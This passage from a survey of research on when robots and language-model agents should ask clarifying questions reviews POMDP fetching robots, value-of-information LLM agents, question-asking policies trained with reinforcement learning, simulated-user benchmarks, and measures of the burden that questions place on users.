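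Solving the equation exactly would require the robot to plan for every possible conversation. This is rarely feasible, so designers use approximations. *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP* (2012) tested an early system with 22 people, who taught a robot to move an object and could signal to it only by pressing the space bar. Each person taught one robot controlled by the POMDP and one controlled by a hidden human, without knowing which was which. On average, they rated the human-controlled robot's intelligence at 9.30 and the POMDP-controlled robot's at 8.26.

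### Expected Myopic Gain

One approximation is to plan many physical actions ahead but only one question. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, by Cohn, Maxim and colleagues at the University of Michigan, presents this method for a robot whose human operator cannot watch it all the time. The robot always knows where it is, but is unsure where its actions will lead or how much the operator values different outcomes. It scores each possible question by the value of information minus a penalty for asking it. To calculate the value of information, it compares whole policies, which are rules that give an action for every state, instead of single actions. For each answer the operator might give, the robot uses the beliefs it would then have to calculate how much better its new best policy would be than its old one.

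Judging both the old and new policies by the updated belief matters when the answer is bad news. If the operator says that a door is locked, the robot expects less reward than before, but the answer still helps because the robot would have gone to the door under the old policy.

Cohn and colleagues prove that the method is optimal when the agent can ask exactly one query, in its current state, and never changes its policy after hearing the answer. They tested it on a small branching tree and a grid of nine squares, using 10,000 randomly drawn versions of each world. On the grid, a query about where an action leads raised the expected reward by 0.715 when the agent chose the query with this method and by 0.382 when it chose at random. The best single query, which the researchers could identify only in hindsight, raised it by 0.740.

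The method also did well when the agent could ask twice. On the grid, the agent gained 1.17 from two queries about where actions lead, compared with 1.25 for the best fixed pair. It gained 2.31 from two queries about rewards, more than the best fixed pair's 2.13, because it could choose its second query after hearing the first answer. Cohn and colleagues could not calculate the best possible two-step plan, so these results don't show how much the agent loses by ignoring the second query when it chooses the first.

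The method can overestimate a query's value if the agent will learn more later anyway. In the tree, it estimated one query's value at 0.0212. The query added only 0.0164 when the agent unexpectedly received one random extra fact after asking, and 0.0121 when it received two. The method can also make the agent ask too early. On the grid, waiting until an answer would affect the next action raised the gain from 0.715 to 0.869 for queries about actions, but made no difference for queries about rewards.

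These were toy worlds with a simulated operator who always knew the right answer. The queries were also unusual because they asked the operator for exact probabilities of where an action leads or what reward a place gives.

### Fetching objects by speech and gesture

In *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback* (2017), Whitney, Rosen and colleagues at Brown University applied a POMDP, which they named FETCH-POMDP, to a robot that hands people items from a table. The hidden state is the item the person wants. The robot can wait, point at an item and ask "this one?", or pick an item, which ends the exchange. With six items on the table, the robot has 13 possible actions.

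The robot earns 10 points for picking the right item and loses 12.5 for picking the wrong one. It loses 6 points for asking a question and 1 for waiting. The researchers first set these penalties to the number of seconds each action takes, then adjusted them in simulations and a pilot study. Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) quotes Rosen as saying that a question from a robot that is already certain "just takes up time".

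These rewards determine how confident the robot should be before it stops asking. If only two items are possible and the answer is reliable, asking and then picking earns 10 − 6 = 4 points. Picking the more likely item immediately is better only if its probability is above about 0.73.

The robot treats speech as an unordered collection of words. Each item has a list of words that people use for it, and a word counts in favour of the items whose lists include it. *Remote Object Fetching with Descriptive Question Asking* (Brennan, 2019), a thesis that extends the model, gives examples in which a red marker and a blue marker start out equally likely. When the robot hears "blue", the probability of the blue marker rises to 0.857. If the robot instead points at the blue marker and hears "yes", the probability rises to 0.99, because 1 percent of answers are assumed to be wrong.

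In the same examples, a plain "no" lowers the probability of the blue marker to 0.01, but "no, not the blue one" lowers it only to 0.057. The robot takes the word "blue" as evidence for the blue marker, even though the person has just rejected it.

To interpret a gesture, the robot extends a line from the person's head through their wrist and measures the angle between that line and each item. The larger the angle, the less likely it is that the person wants that item. The model allows for an error with a standard deviation of 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees. The robot chooses an action by planning two steps ahead, using 10 sampled observations for each action it considers.

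Whitney and colleagues tested the system with 16 people and a table holding two identical bowls, two identical markers and two identical spoons. Half the participants stood 1.22 metres from items 45 cm apart, and the others stood 3.2 metres from items 15 cm apart. For the second group, neighbouring items differed in direction by only about 0.05 radians, well within the pointing error assumed in the model, so pointing could not reliably distinguish them.

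Each participant made 18 requests to each of three versions of the robot. One used FETCH-POMDP, one never asked questions, and one always asked at least one question and kept asking until it was 95 percent sure. FETCH-POMDP compared with the other two as follows.

| Items | Compared with never asking | Compared with always asking |
|---|---|---|
| Close together | 11.1% more accurate; 0.59 seconds slower, not significant | 1.05 seconds faster; no significant difference in accuracy |
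| Far apart | No significant difference in speed or accuracy | 3.28 seconds faster; no significant difference in accuracy |

Across both layouts, FETCH-POMDP was 25 percent faster than always asking. The researchers had expected always asking to be the most accurate when the items were close together, but its average accuracy was slightly lower. They attribute this to the speech recogniser, which repeatedly transcribed "yes" as "hand", so each extra question risked another error. A robot that never asked could only wait when it was unsure, and because people didn't realise it needed more information, the exchange sometimes stalled.

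Brennan added questions about attributes, such as "is it blue?", which should reduce the maximum number of questions for six objects from five to three. In a first trial with three people, the exchanges took 63, 57 and 62 seconds with the new questions, and 29, 33 and 91 seconds without them. People who could see the objects already described them precisely, so the extra questions added little. Brennan then switched to a user in another room, who might ask for "the spoon" without knowing there are two.

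### Objects in a pile

When a robot can see everything on a table, it is uncertain only about what the person wants. In a pile, the requested object may also be out of sight or trapped under something else. *INVIGORATE* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) adds these possibilities to the hidden state. Neural networks detect the objects, match them to the user's words and estimate which ones block others, and the POMDP treats all of these outputs as uncertain observations. The robot can ask "Do you mean the cup on top?", remove whatever is blocking the likely target, or clear away the visible objects to see what is underneath.

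INVIGORATE's planner subtracts 2 points for each question and 10 for a failure. It looks at most three steps ahead because its designers assume that more than three questions would annoy people. In a test with 100 requests, INVIGORATE retrieved the right object 83 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a system that followed the neural networks' best guesses. It asked an average of 0.65 questions per request. Without questions, its success rate fell by about 17 percent, mainly because it picked up the wrong object.

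The researchers also replaced the planner with a simpler rule, which they describe as close to one-step planning. The rule asked a question whenever several grasps had similar expected rewards. Over 200 tests, the full planner asked slightly more questions and failed less often, and both differences were statistically significant. Its total reward was also higher, but not significantly, so the experiment is only weak evidence that planning several questions ahead is worth the extra questions.

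A planner can't correct for a neural network that is confidently wrong. In one test, a user wanted a black remote control that was partly hidden. The network gave it a very low score, so the robot picked up a white remote without asking.

Later researchers have concentrated on improving the robot's belief. *LEGS-POMDP* (He, Tellex and Liu, 2026), also from Brown, describes a search robot that combines speech, gestures and vision. In simulation, it found the right object 89 percent of the time with both speech and gestures, 71 percent with speech alone and 62 percent with gestures alone. In a separate test without human input, a planner that looked ahead succeeded in 96 percent of trials, compared with 68 percent for a rule that always moved towards the most likely location.

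The robot can only move, look and declare that it has found the object, so it cannot check its interpretation with the user. When the simulated speech was wrong, its success rate fell to 9 percent, compared with 48 percent when it had no instruction. When speech and gesture conflicted, it fell to 2 percent. A question would be especially useful in these cases, provided the robot could recognise that something was wrong.

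*MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) lets a robot ask questions but returns to a one-step rule because the robot has to respond in real time. A model that processes images and text proposes and scores candidate objects, and the system combines these scores with the direction of the user's gesture. The robot may then ask one yes-or-no question about a feature such as colour or position, if the answer is worth more than the penalty for asking.

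In one test, two bottles had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41, and the robot asked before picking one up. Over eight tasks with three attempts each, asking questions raised the number of successful plans from 20 to 22 out of 24. Combining speech with gesture made a much larger difference, since neither alone led to more than 11 successful plans.

### Learning when to ask

All these planners need a designer to specify how likely each observation is in each state. Reinforcement learning avoids this by letting an agent practise in simulation and strengthening the choices that lead to reward. The problem is still a POMDP, but the agent learns to choose its next action directly from what it has seen and heard.

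Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, used this method for a task they call ASK-TO-ACT. In a simulated home, the user says "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" but has a specific cup in mind. The agent has to explore the home, find the cups and ask about their appearance, location or size. It is a small language model that also processes images, and at each step it chooses one of 116 ready-made skills or writes a question. Its reward has five parts:

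- 10 points for completing the task;
- 2.5 points for each subgoal, such as picking up the right cup;
- up to 1 point in total for useful questions;
- a loss of 0.05 for each question over a limit;
- a loss of 0.01 for every step.

By default, the limit on questions is the minimum number needed to identify the object. An LLM with a full description of the scene and the target works out in advance which subgoals and questions should earn points. It also answers the yes-or-no questions.

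The researchers tested the agent in new scenes and on new tasks that required more questions than the training tasks. For example, an agent that had practised with two differently coloured objects might face three or four. The researchers compared the agent with versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and with the same small model trained to imitate successful examples. The question ratio in the table is the number of questions asked divided by the minimum needed.

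| Agent | Success, new scenes | Question ratio | Success, new tasks | Question ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2% | 1.9 | 19.8% | 1.1 |
| Small model trained on examples | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o with text notes on what it has explored | 61.8% | 3.2 | 49.2% | 2.2 |
| Small model with reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o with a full text description of the home | 96.2% | 2.3 | 94.7% | 1.9 |

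Both text-based versions of GPT-4o also received worked examples. The difference between their results shows how much harder the task is when the agent has to find the objects itself.

An agent trained without the ability to ask questions succeeded in 33.7 percent of the new scenes, no better than picking one of the matching objects at random. An agent that could ask also needed a reward for useful questions. When rewarded only for subgoals, it asked 3.8 times the minimum number of questions but succeeded just 34.9 percent of the time. It never succeeded when rewarded only for finishing the task.

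Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained agents with limits of one, two and four questions above the minimum. Agents with higher limits succeeded more often but also asked more questions. Even under the strictest limit, the agent asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary in new scenes. This is not surprising, because the reward penalizes extra questions only slightly. An agent that asks five questions when a task needs two loses 0.18 points, including the penalty for the extra steps, while success earns 10 points.

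Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, did this kind of training in conditions closer to those of a real home. Their agent knows where the furniture is but has to find the objects with its camera. For example, when a user asks for snacks from the dining table, it can go there, find a piece of bread and two doughnuts, and ask which the user would like. It succeeded in 56.9 percent of simulated tasks that required a conversation, more than the leading commercial models the researchers tested. On a physical robot with two arms, it completed 47 of 60 tasks of various kinds.

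*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) applies a similar idea to a robot that explores an area under a remote operator's supervision. The robot learns from recorded missions to estimate how well it will do with and without the operator's help. It asks for waypoints, so its questions are about how to make progress rather than what the operator meant.

### Prices, objects and answers

Learning removes some of the designer's work, but someone still has to set the penalty for asking a question, and these penalties differ enormously. The table shows how confident a robot must be before picking an object immediately is better than asking, assuming there are two possible objects and the answer is reliable. For ASK-TO-ACT, the calculation counts only the reward for completing the task and uses the penalty for a question over the limit, including the penalty for the step.

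| System | Difference between right and wrong pick | Price of a question | Ask below |
|---|---|---|---|
| FETCH-POMDP | 22.5 | 6 | 0.73 |
| INVIGORATE | 10 | 2 | 0.80 |
| ASK-TO-ACT | 10 | 0.06 | 0.994 |

A robot that is 90 percent sure would pick the object under the first two sets of rewards and ask under the third. The designers chose these rewards to make their systems work well, and did not measure how much a question burdens the user. Each system also penalizes every wrong object equally, so a robot loses as much for fetching the wrong spoon as for fetching the wrong medicine.

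*PACT* (2026), on a robot that helps the same person over many days, has a similar limitation. Its learning agent earns 1 point for correctly staying silent and loses 1 point for failing to ask a necessary question. Each question carries a penalty c, so a necessary question earns 1 - c points and an unnecessary one loses c. Asking has the higher expected reward for that step only when the chance that the question is necessary is above (1 + c) / 3. Even if c is zero, staying silent has the higher expected reward when that chance is 30 percent, however serious the mistake would be. The system also enforces a daily limit on questions.

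Planning also gets harder as the number of objects grows. With six items, FETCH-POMDP considers up to 13 actions and 10 observations at each step, or about 17,000 branches over two steps. With 60 items, there would be nearly 1.5 million. Lu and colleagues reduce the work by keeping only the most likely candidates, enough to account for at least 90 percent of the belief, but the robot can then discard the right object before it asks. A learned agent doesn't search through these branches, but it can still struggle when there are more objects to tell apart, as ASK-TO-ACT's lower success on new tasks suggests.

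Most of these systems also assume unusually good answers. INVIGORATE stops considering other objects once the user says "yes", and Lu and colleagues' robot assumes that every answer is correct. In ASK-TO-ACT, the LLM that answers can see the whole scene, knows the target and handles only three types of question. *ZeroHero* (2026) allows up to eight questions per task in the agent's own words, but a program with private information about the task still answers them. Mi and colleagues' simulated user has a more limited view, because it learns about the scene from what the agent has found, but the researchers allow it to want only objects that are present.

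## Language-model agents that estimate what an answer is worth

An agent that runs on a large language model may receive a request about almost anything, so its designer can't list every possible meaning in advance or specify how likely each reply is. Several recent agents have the language model list the possible meanings and estimate how likely each reply is. The program around the model then does the arithmetic and decides whether to ask.

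### How the model supplies each part

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the example of a user who asks, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The 1947 film, a 1973 television version and the 1994 remake each had a different actor. An agent can send the language model five kinds of prompt to work out whether to ask which version the user means. The numbers here are invented.

1. The model proposes intents: the user may mean the 1947 film, the remake or the television version.
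2. It scores how well each intent fits the conversation, say 9, 5 and 1 out of 10. The program divides by the total to get a belief of 0.6, 0.33 and 0.07.
3. It drafts possible questions, such as "Which version do you mean?"
4. For each intent, it plays a user who has that intent and writes the reply.
5. It drafts an answer to the original request and scores the answer under each intent. "Edmund Gwenn" scores 1 if the user meant the 1947 film and 0 otherwise.

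Answering "Edmund Gwenn" immediately has an expected score of 0.6. After any of the simulated replies, the agent could give an answer that scores 1. The question is therefore worth 0.4, and the agent should ask it if the penalty for asking is less than that.

### Animals, illnesses, flights and shopping

Dong and colleagues repeat this calculation at every turn. The model drafts a few questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, such as yes or no. The program asks the question whose value exceeds the penalty for asking by the most. If no question's value exceeds the penalty, it acts. To find out how an answer would change the model's probabilities, the program adds the imagined question and answer to the conversation and has the model estimate them again.

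The researchers tested this method in four domains, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- In animal guessing, the agent identifies one of 100 animals. A correct guess earns 1 point.
- In medical diagnosis, it chooses among 15 conditions, starting from a real conversation between a doctor and a patient. A correct diagnosis earns 10 points.
- In flight booking, it sees five of a user's past choices and predicts which of three new flights the user will prefer.
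- In online shopping, it receives requests from which the researchers have removed details, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" becomes "buy a t-shirt".

The tenfold difference in points between animals and illnesses shows whether the agent responds to the stakes. The paper describes one case of each, both with a penalty of 0.05 per question. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca with only 55 percent confidence. An agent with a 90 percent confidence threshold needed 17 questions to reach the same answer. In the medical case, the threshold agent reached 90 percent after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. At that point the value-of-information agent estimated that another question was worth 0.70, so it continued to question 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation.

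The averages are less clear-cut. When the penalty per question rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the agent using Gemini cut its questions from 8.5 to 4.2 per game in the animal task but only from 7.6 to 7.0 in the medical task, as the difference in stakes would suggest. The agent using GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour in either task.

Dong and colleagues compared their method with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when to ask, or used a confidence threshold. They tried several fixed numbers and thresholds and kept the best setting for each task and penalty per question. Their method, which needs no such tuning, matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows the combined score for animals and illnesses with Gemini.

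| Question cost | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

At the highest penalty per question, the agent would have done better by never asking. An agent with accurate estimates would not ask questions that lose points on average, so this one probably overestimated what the answers were worth. The count of 18 also seems to include narrow losses as matches. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, for example, the method scored 14.14 on the guessing tasks, while asking a fixed 20 questions per animal and 10 per patient scored 14.40.

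Some of the benefit comes from asking better questions. With Gemini, the value-of-information agent was right 55 percent of the time after asking fewer than eight medical questions, compared with 30 percent for an agent that always asked ten. The less accurate agent asked more questions, so knowing when to stop can't explain the difference.

### Requests without a list of meanings

In the guessing games, the agent receives the full list of animals or illnesses. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, has the model write its own list of five possible intents, each of which would call for a different answer. The model can drop or replace intents as the conversation continues. It also drafts five questions and, for each intent, simulates one user reply to each question. If the user can correct a wrong answer, REVOIR adds the value of what it would learn from the correction to the value of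 acting immediately, so it asks less.

REVOIR also subtracts a cost for each message, based on its length. The user sets a budget for the number of words they are willing to read or write in a message, and the cost is:

C = max(0, words − budget) / budget

With a reading budget of 100 words, a 150-word question carries a penalty of 0.5, half the difference between the worst and best possible answers. A one-line question carries no penalty, even if it interrupts the user at a bad moment.

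The researchers tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions with several possible meanings each. One language model played a user with a particular meaning in mind, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, when its first answer was final:

| Method | Questions asked | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
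| Prompt the model to reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| Ask until the belief is concentrated enough | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Information gain, small word budget | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Information gain, large word budget | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| REVOIR, small word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, large word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Model that sees the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR did better than information gain at both budgets, and with the large budget it also asked far fewer questions. Its main advantage over ordinary prompting was that it asked half as many questions for nearly the same score. With larger models, its answers also scored higher than ordinary prompting's.

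Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran a prompted agent on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and inconsistently. They conclude that the model used the extra reasoning to try to improve its answer rather than to check whether it had understood the request.

Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, often avoided asking by covering several meanings in one answer. For the Santa question, it listed the actors from four versions. When it used some reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than those of any method that asked questions. But the scoring did not penalise length, and a user who wanted one name might find the list a nuisance.

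The other benchmark, ADAPT, is a text simulation of a household with more than 230 objects. A user might ask for an omelette without mentioning that they want non-dairy milk or prefer to have their drink first. The score is the percentage of these hidden preferences that the agent satisfies. For this task, REVOIR asks all its questions before it starts cooking.

When REVOIR had examples of users' preferences, it satisfied 56.0 percent of preferences for new users and 58.8 percent for users whose profiles were among the examples. A model that earlier researchers had trained to ask questions for this benchmark reached 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked scored about 6 percentage points lower than REVOIR. Without examples, REVOIR fell to 49.5 percent for new users and 51.5 percent for the others, about the same as the agent that always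 asked, but it used an eleventh of the questions.

The agent presumably stopped asking because it expected almost no gain from another answer, although more than 40 percent of the preferences were still unmet. The penalty for asking had little to do with the low number of questions. It was 0.0005 per question, so the agent would ask if it expected the answer to raise the share of satisfied preferences by more than 0.05 percentage points. REVOIR also did much better without examples when it stored its belief about each kind of preference independently, so the comparison with the trained model doesn't isolate the effect of the decision rule.

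### Training a model to ask

These calculations use many tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes. On CondAmbigQA, REVOIR used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens per request, compared with 2,600 for ordinary prompting. Other researchers train a model in advance so that it can produce a useful question directly.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* trains a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. During training, the program has the text of the user's true goal. It measures how probable the model finds that text before and after each exchange, and the reward is the average change per token:

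Reward = average of [log P(token | after the answer) − log P(token | before the question)]

If the average log-probability rises, the answer has moved the model towards the true goal. An answer that makes the model more certain of the wrong goal earns a negative reward. *CLAIM* (2026) samples possible answers to a request, groups those with similar meanings and chooses the question that most reduces the entropy across the groups. These choices become training data. The measure has no penalty for false certainty, so a question can score well by making the model more confident in a wrong answer.

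The simulated user also affects what a model learns. If the simulated user reveals its goal in response to any vague question, the model gets a high reward for asking vague questions. Training for the customer-service system therefore used a strict simulated user that gives details only in response to specific, relevant questions.

The model was trained on retail tasks and tested on retail and airline tasks. In one comparison, it raised the agent's success rate from 16.5 to 18.3 percent on retail tasks and from 14.3 to 17.3 percent on airline tasks. A model rewarded according to a language model's rating of each question did equally well on retail tasks but lowered airline success to 8.0 percent. There were only 50 airline tasks, so a 3-point improvement amounts to one or two tasks per run.

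In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) base their reward more directly on the value of information. They start with a detailed description of a photograph, remove up to 15 details and rewrite the rest as a short request for an image. The assistant asks a simulated user questions and then writes a full description for an image generator. Its reward is the share of the removed details that this description contains.

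This reward approximates the total value of the questions. The improvements from each question add up to the final result minus what the assistant could have achieved from the request alone. Because that starting point is fixed, an assistant that maximises the final result also maximises their total value, provided it uses the answers well. The assistant can ask only as many questions as there are missing details, and the reward includes no penalty for asking.

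With simulated users who answered every question, training raised the share of details recovered from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. Without asking questions, the trained model recovered 13.6 percent and the original model 14.8 percent, so the improvement did not come from better guessing. When the trained model could choose how many questions to ask, it usually asked too few and recovered fewer details.

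Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the assistant with 76 people. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image and answered questions for as long as they wanted. Over 456 rounds, the averages were:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time per round | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
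| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got closer to the image they wanted, in less time and with fewer questions, but they had to read and write more. This is unusually good evidence that training with simulated users can help real users. It is little help in working out when an assistant should stop asking, because the participants decided that. They could also look at the photograph throughout, whereas someone planning a kitchen or a holiday may not yet know the answers.

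The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who lost patience at unpredictable times, expecting it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. In tests with impatient users, it recovered 65.9 percent of the details, slightly less than the 69.1 percent recovered by the version trained with patient users.

Some missing information is important but hard for the user to supply. *Asking What Matters* studies this problem in software engineering, where a person reporting a bug may not know which part of the program caused it. It trains a model with one reward for asking about information that predicts success and another for asking questions that users can realistically answer.

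None of these training methods lets a user tell the model how much questions bother them. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, do this by giving the model two prices with each request: α for a question and β for each word of the final answer. The reward is:

Reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words)

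Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The model can guess, ask or answer several interpretations at once. One question in their data asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. Suppose that either asking or answering for both teams raises expected accuracy by 40 points, and that covering both adds 20 words. The best choice then depends on the prices:

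| α | β | Loss from asking | Loss from covering both | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 20 | Ask |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 20 | Cover both |
| 50 | 3 | 50 | 60 | Guess |

To train the model, the researchers generated many conversations between it and a simulated user under different penalties. For each request and pair of penalties, they found the sequence of choices with the highest average reward across all interpretations of the request, then trained the model on the best conversations that followed that sequence. Averaging keeps the model from learning to guess just because one guess happened to be right.

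Models that only received the penalties in a prompt did not adjust to them, even when they reasoned about the reward in writing. You and colleagues found a similar insensitivity to the penalty for consulting an expert. After training, the model adjusted its behaviour and responded sensibly to penalties it had not seen before. Someone still has to supply the penalties, and Berant and colleagues leave inferring them from a user's behaviour to later work.

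### When the model's estimates are wrong

Agents like REVOIR use the same model to propose the intents, weigh them, draft the questions, simulate the replies and judge the results. If the model has misunderstood the request, every step may repeat the mistake. Suppose the user who asked about Santa meant a local stage production. If that possibility isn't among the model's five proposals, no simulated user will mention it, and the agent will assign no value to a question that could reveal it. If all five proposals call for the same answer, the agent will calculate that asking has no value, even if they are all wrong.

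The model can also overestimate a question's value. Suppose it gives the 1947 film a probability of 0.6 and considers asking, "Is this for a quiz?" The reply is irrelevant, but the model might become more confident because the conversation is longer. If it raises the probability to 0.8 after either "yes" or "no", the program calculates that the question is worth 0.2. A correct update would leave the average probability at 0.6 and the value at zero. A language model asked for new probabilities after each imagined reply may not preserve that average.

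Dong and colleagues checked how well their models' probabilities matched the truth. The match was reasonable for animals but weaker for illnesses, where a correct answer is worth ten times as much. The calculated value of a question is therefore less reliable for illnesses, where the stakes are higher.

Both methods also look only one question ahead, which can make an agent stop too soon, as in the four-cups example. In Dong and colleagues' medical case, the estimated values of successive questions early in the conversation were 0.6, 0.34 and 2.15. If the question cost had been 0.5, the agent would have stopped at 0.34 and missed the more valuable question after it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in REVOIR.

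### How realistic the simulated users are

Except for the study with 76 participants, these results come from simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read conversations from their experiment and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The people agreed with the simulator in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 where it rejected an answer. When they disagreed with it, they were usually more lenient. Real users might therefore accept some guesses that count as failures in the experiment.

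The researchers also tested simulated users who responded to 20 percent of questions with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR did not account for such replies, but it still gave the best answers when its first answer was final. These replies waste a question but, unlike wrong answers, don't mislead the agent.

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, Drift-Bench++. Its simulated users may leave out a requirement, give a wrong value, rely on a false assumption or express themselves confusingly. Each question uses up some of their limited patience, and a proposal that the user rejects uses more. When too little patience remains for another question, the agent has to act on what it knows.

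The user's intent may also change during the conversation without the user saying so. Sometimes the agent's own question causes the change. For example, a question about colour might make a shopper reconsider which colour they want. In the POMDPs for fetching objects, questions don't change the user's intent. A language-model agent that makes the same assumption may permanently rule out an interpretation that later becomes correct.

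The table shows how often several agents, all using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed tasks in a simulated shop and two customer-service settings. Just Ask is a plain clarification strategy, BED-LLM chooses questions by information gain, and Calibrate-Then-Act takes costs into account. The last agent, which the researchers built for comparison, applies lessons from earlier tasks.

| Agent | Shopping | Retail service | Airline service |
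|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 52.5% | 49.9% | 46.6% |
| Just Ask | 54.8% | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Calibrate-Then-Act | 53.2% | 65.8% | 56.9% |
| BED-LLM | 56.0% | 70.2% | 59.0% |
| Learns from earlier tasks | 58.0% | 71.4% | 59.5% |

Asking helped far more in customer service, where an agent can change an order or a booking, than in shopping. The more elaborate methods did little better than plain asking, and Calibrate-Then-Act did slightly worse than Just Ask in two of the three settings. An agent using another method, which keeps a graph of the agent's beliefs, completed only 45.6 percent of shopping tasks, fewer than the agent that never asked. The comparison did not include REVOIR or Dong and colleagues' method, but a rule based on the value of information did poorly in a separate customer-service test, covered in the next section.

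No agent recovered even half of the hidden requirements in any setting. Only 35 percent of BED-LLM's questions to shoppers addressed a requirement that was still unresolved. In nearly half of its successful purchases, the agent had not been told everything the shopper wanted, so it had either inferred the rest or been lucky.

The users in Drift-Bench++ are simulated too, but the problems they pose also occur with real users. Zhang and colleagues examined 16,596 conversations that a commercial agent had over ten weeks. Among those on which two judges agreed, 23.7 percent showed some mismatch between what the user said and what they wanted. On average, the agent took more actions in these conversations and received lower ratings from people.

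## Measuring what a question costs the user

The agents in the previous section subtracted a penalty for each question, but their designers chose the penalties without measuring how much effort a question takes. An agent pesters the user if the penalty is too low and guesses when it should have asked if the penalty is too high. Researchers have tried to set better penalties by counting questions or words, timing answers, having people rate their workload, and working out how much task quality a user would give up to avoid a question.

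### Counts, times and ratings

Counting questions is the easiest measure, but it gives a one-word confirmation the same weight as a request for a full travel itinerary. Counting words, as REVOIR does, partly corrects for this, but a short question can still be hard to answer. For example, the user may have to crawl under a desk to answer the six-word question "Which router model do you have?"

Time is a more useful measure for the decision rule because mistakes also take time to correct. *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) timed people as they answered questions from a robot looking for an object. The median was 2.69 seconds for a yes/no question and 9.25 seconds for an open one. In the earlier desk-papers example, suppose the owner needs two minutes to notice and correct an archiving mistake. That mistake had a loss of 5, so one unit of loss equals 24 seconds. A yes/no question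 then amounts to a loss of about 0.11, and an open question to about 0.39.

With a question cost of 0.11, the robot should ask whenever the chance of "shred" is between about 2 and 99.9 percent, which is nearly always. Most owners would soon stop using it. Answering time is only part of the burden, because the owner also has to stop what they are doing, find their place again and put up with the annoyance.

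Workload questionnaires measure some of the burden that timing a task misses. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people finish a task and then rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, the effort it took, their frustration, and how well they think they did. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* used it in a game in which people carried out a robot's written requests for help. The ratings describe a whole round of the game, including finding and connecting the robot's parts. To isolate the burden of a question, researchers would have to compare ratings of the same task with and without it. They would still need a common scale to weigh the difference against the harm of a wrong guess, such as a lost document.

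### A charge for each message

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang and colleagues combine a count of questions with two ratings of each one. They call the result the user-attention cost:

Attention cost = Σ [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)]

The sum runs over the messages in which the agent makes an optional request. Messages that the service's rules require, such as identity checks, are free. A language model acts as judge and assigns both ratings from the conversation so far, without seeing the user's reply:

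- Readability, r, runs from 0 to 20. It depends on whether the message makes clear what the agent needs and why, asks for one thing, is easy to answer, makes any requested action concrete, and is short.
- Question value, v, runs from 0 to 10. It is high only if the conversation doesn't already contain the answer, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it, and the user can supply it.

Each optional message therefore adds between 1 and 3 units to the user's burden. Suppose a customer wants to exchange shoes for a larger size. The first pair of ratings below comes from an example by Zhang and colleagues, and the rest of the session is invented.

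| Agent's message | Readability | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the customer's email address, as the rules require | – | – | 0 |
| Asks whether black would do, since brown is out of stock | 16 | 8 | 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 |
| Asks the customer to confirm that they mean their only order | 18 | 2 | 1 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.9 |
| Whole session | | | 3.3 |

The last question is easier to read than the one about the colour, but it burdens the user more because the agent could have found out without asking that there was only one order.

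A designer who uses this number in the earlier decision rule may count a useless answer against the question twice. The value of information is already low when the answer is useless, and the formula then adds a penalty for the same uselessness. Some penalty is still reasonable if pointless questions irritate people more than useful ones.

### What makes a conversation tiring

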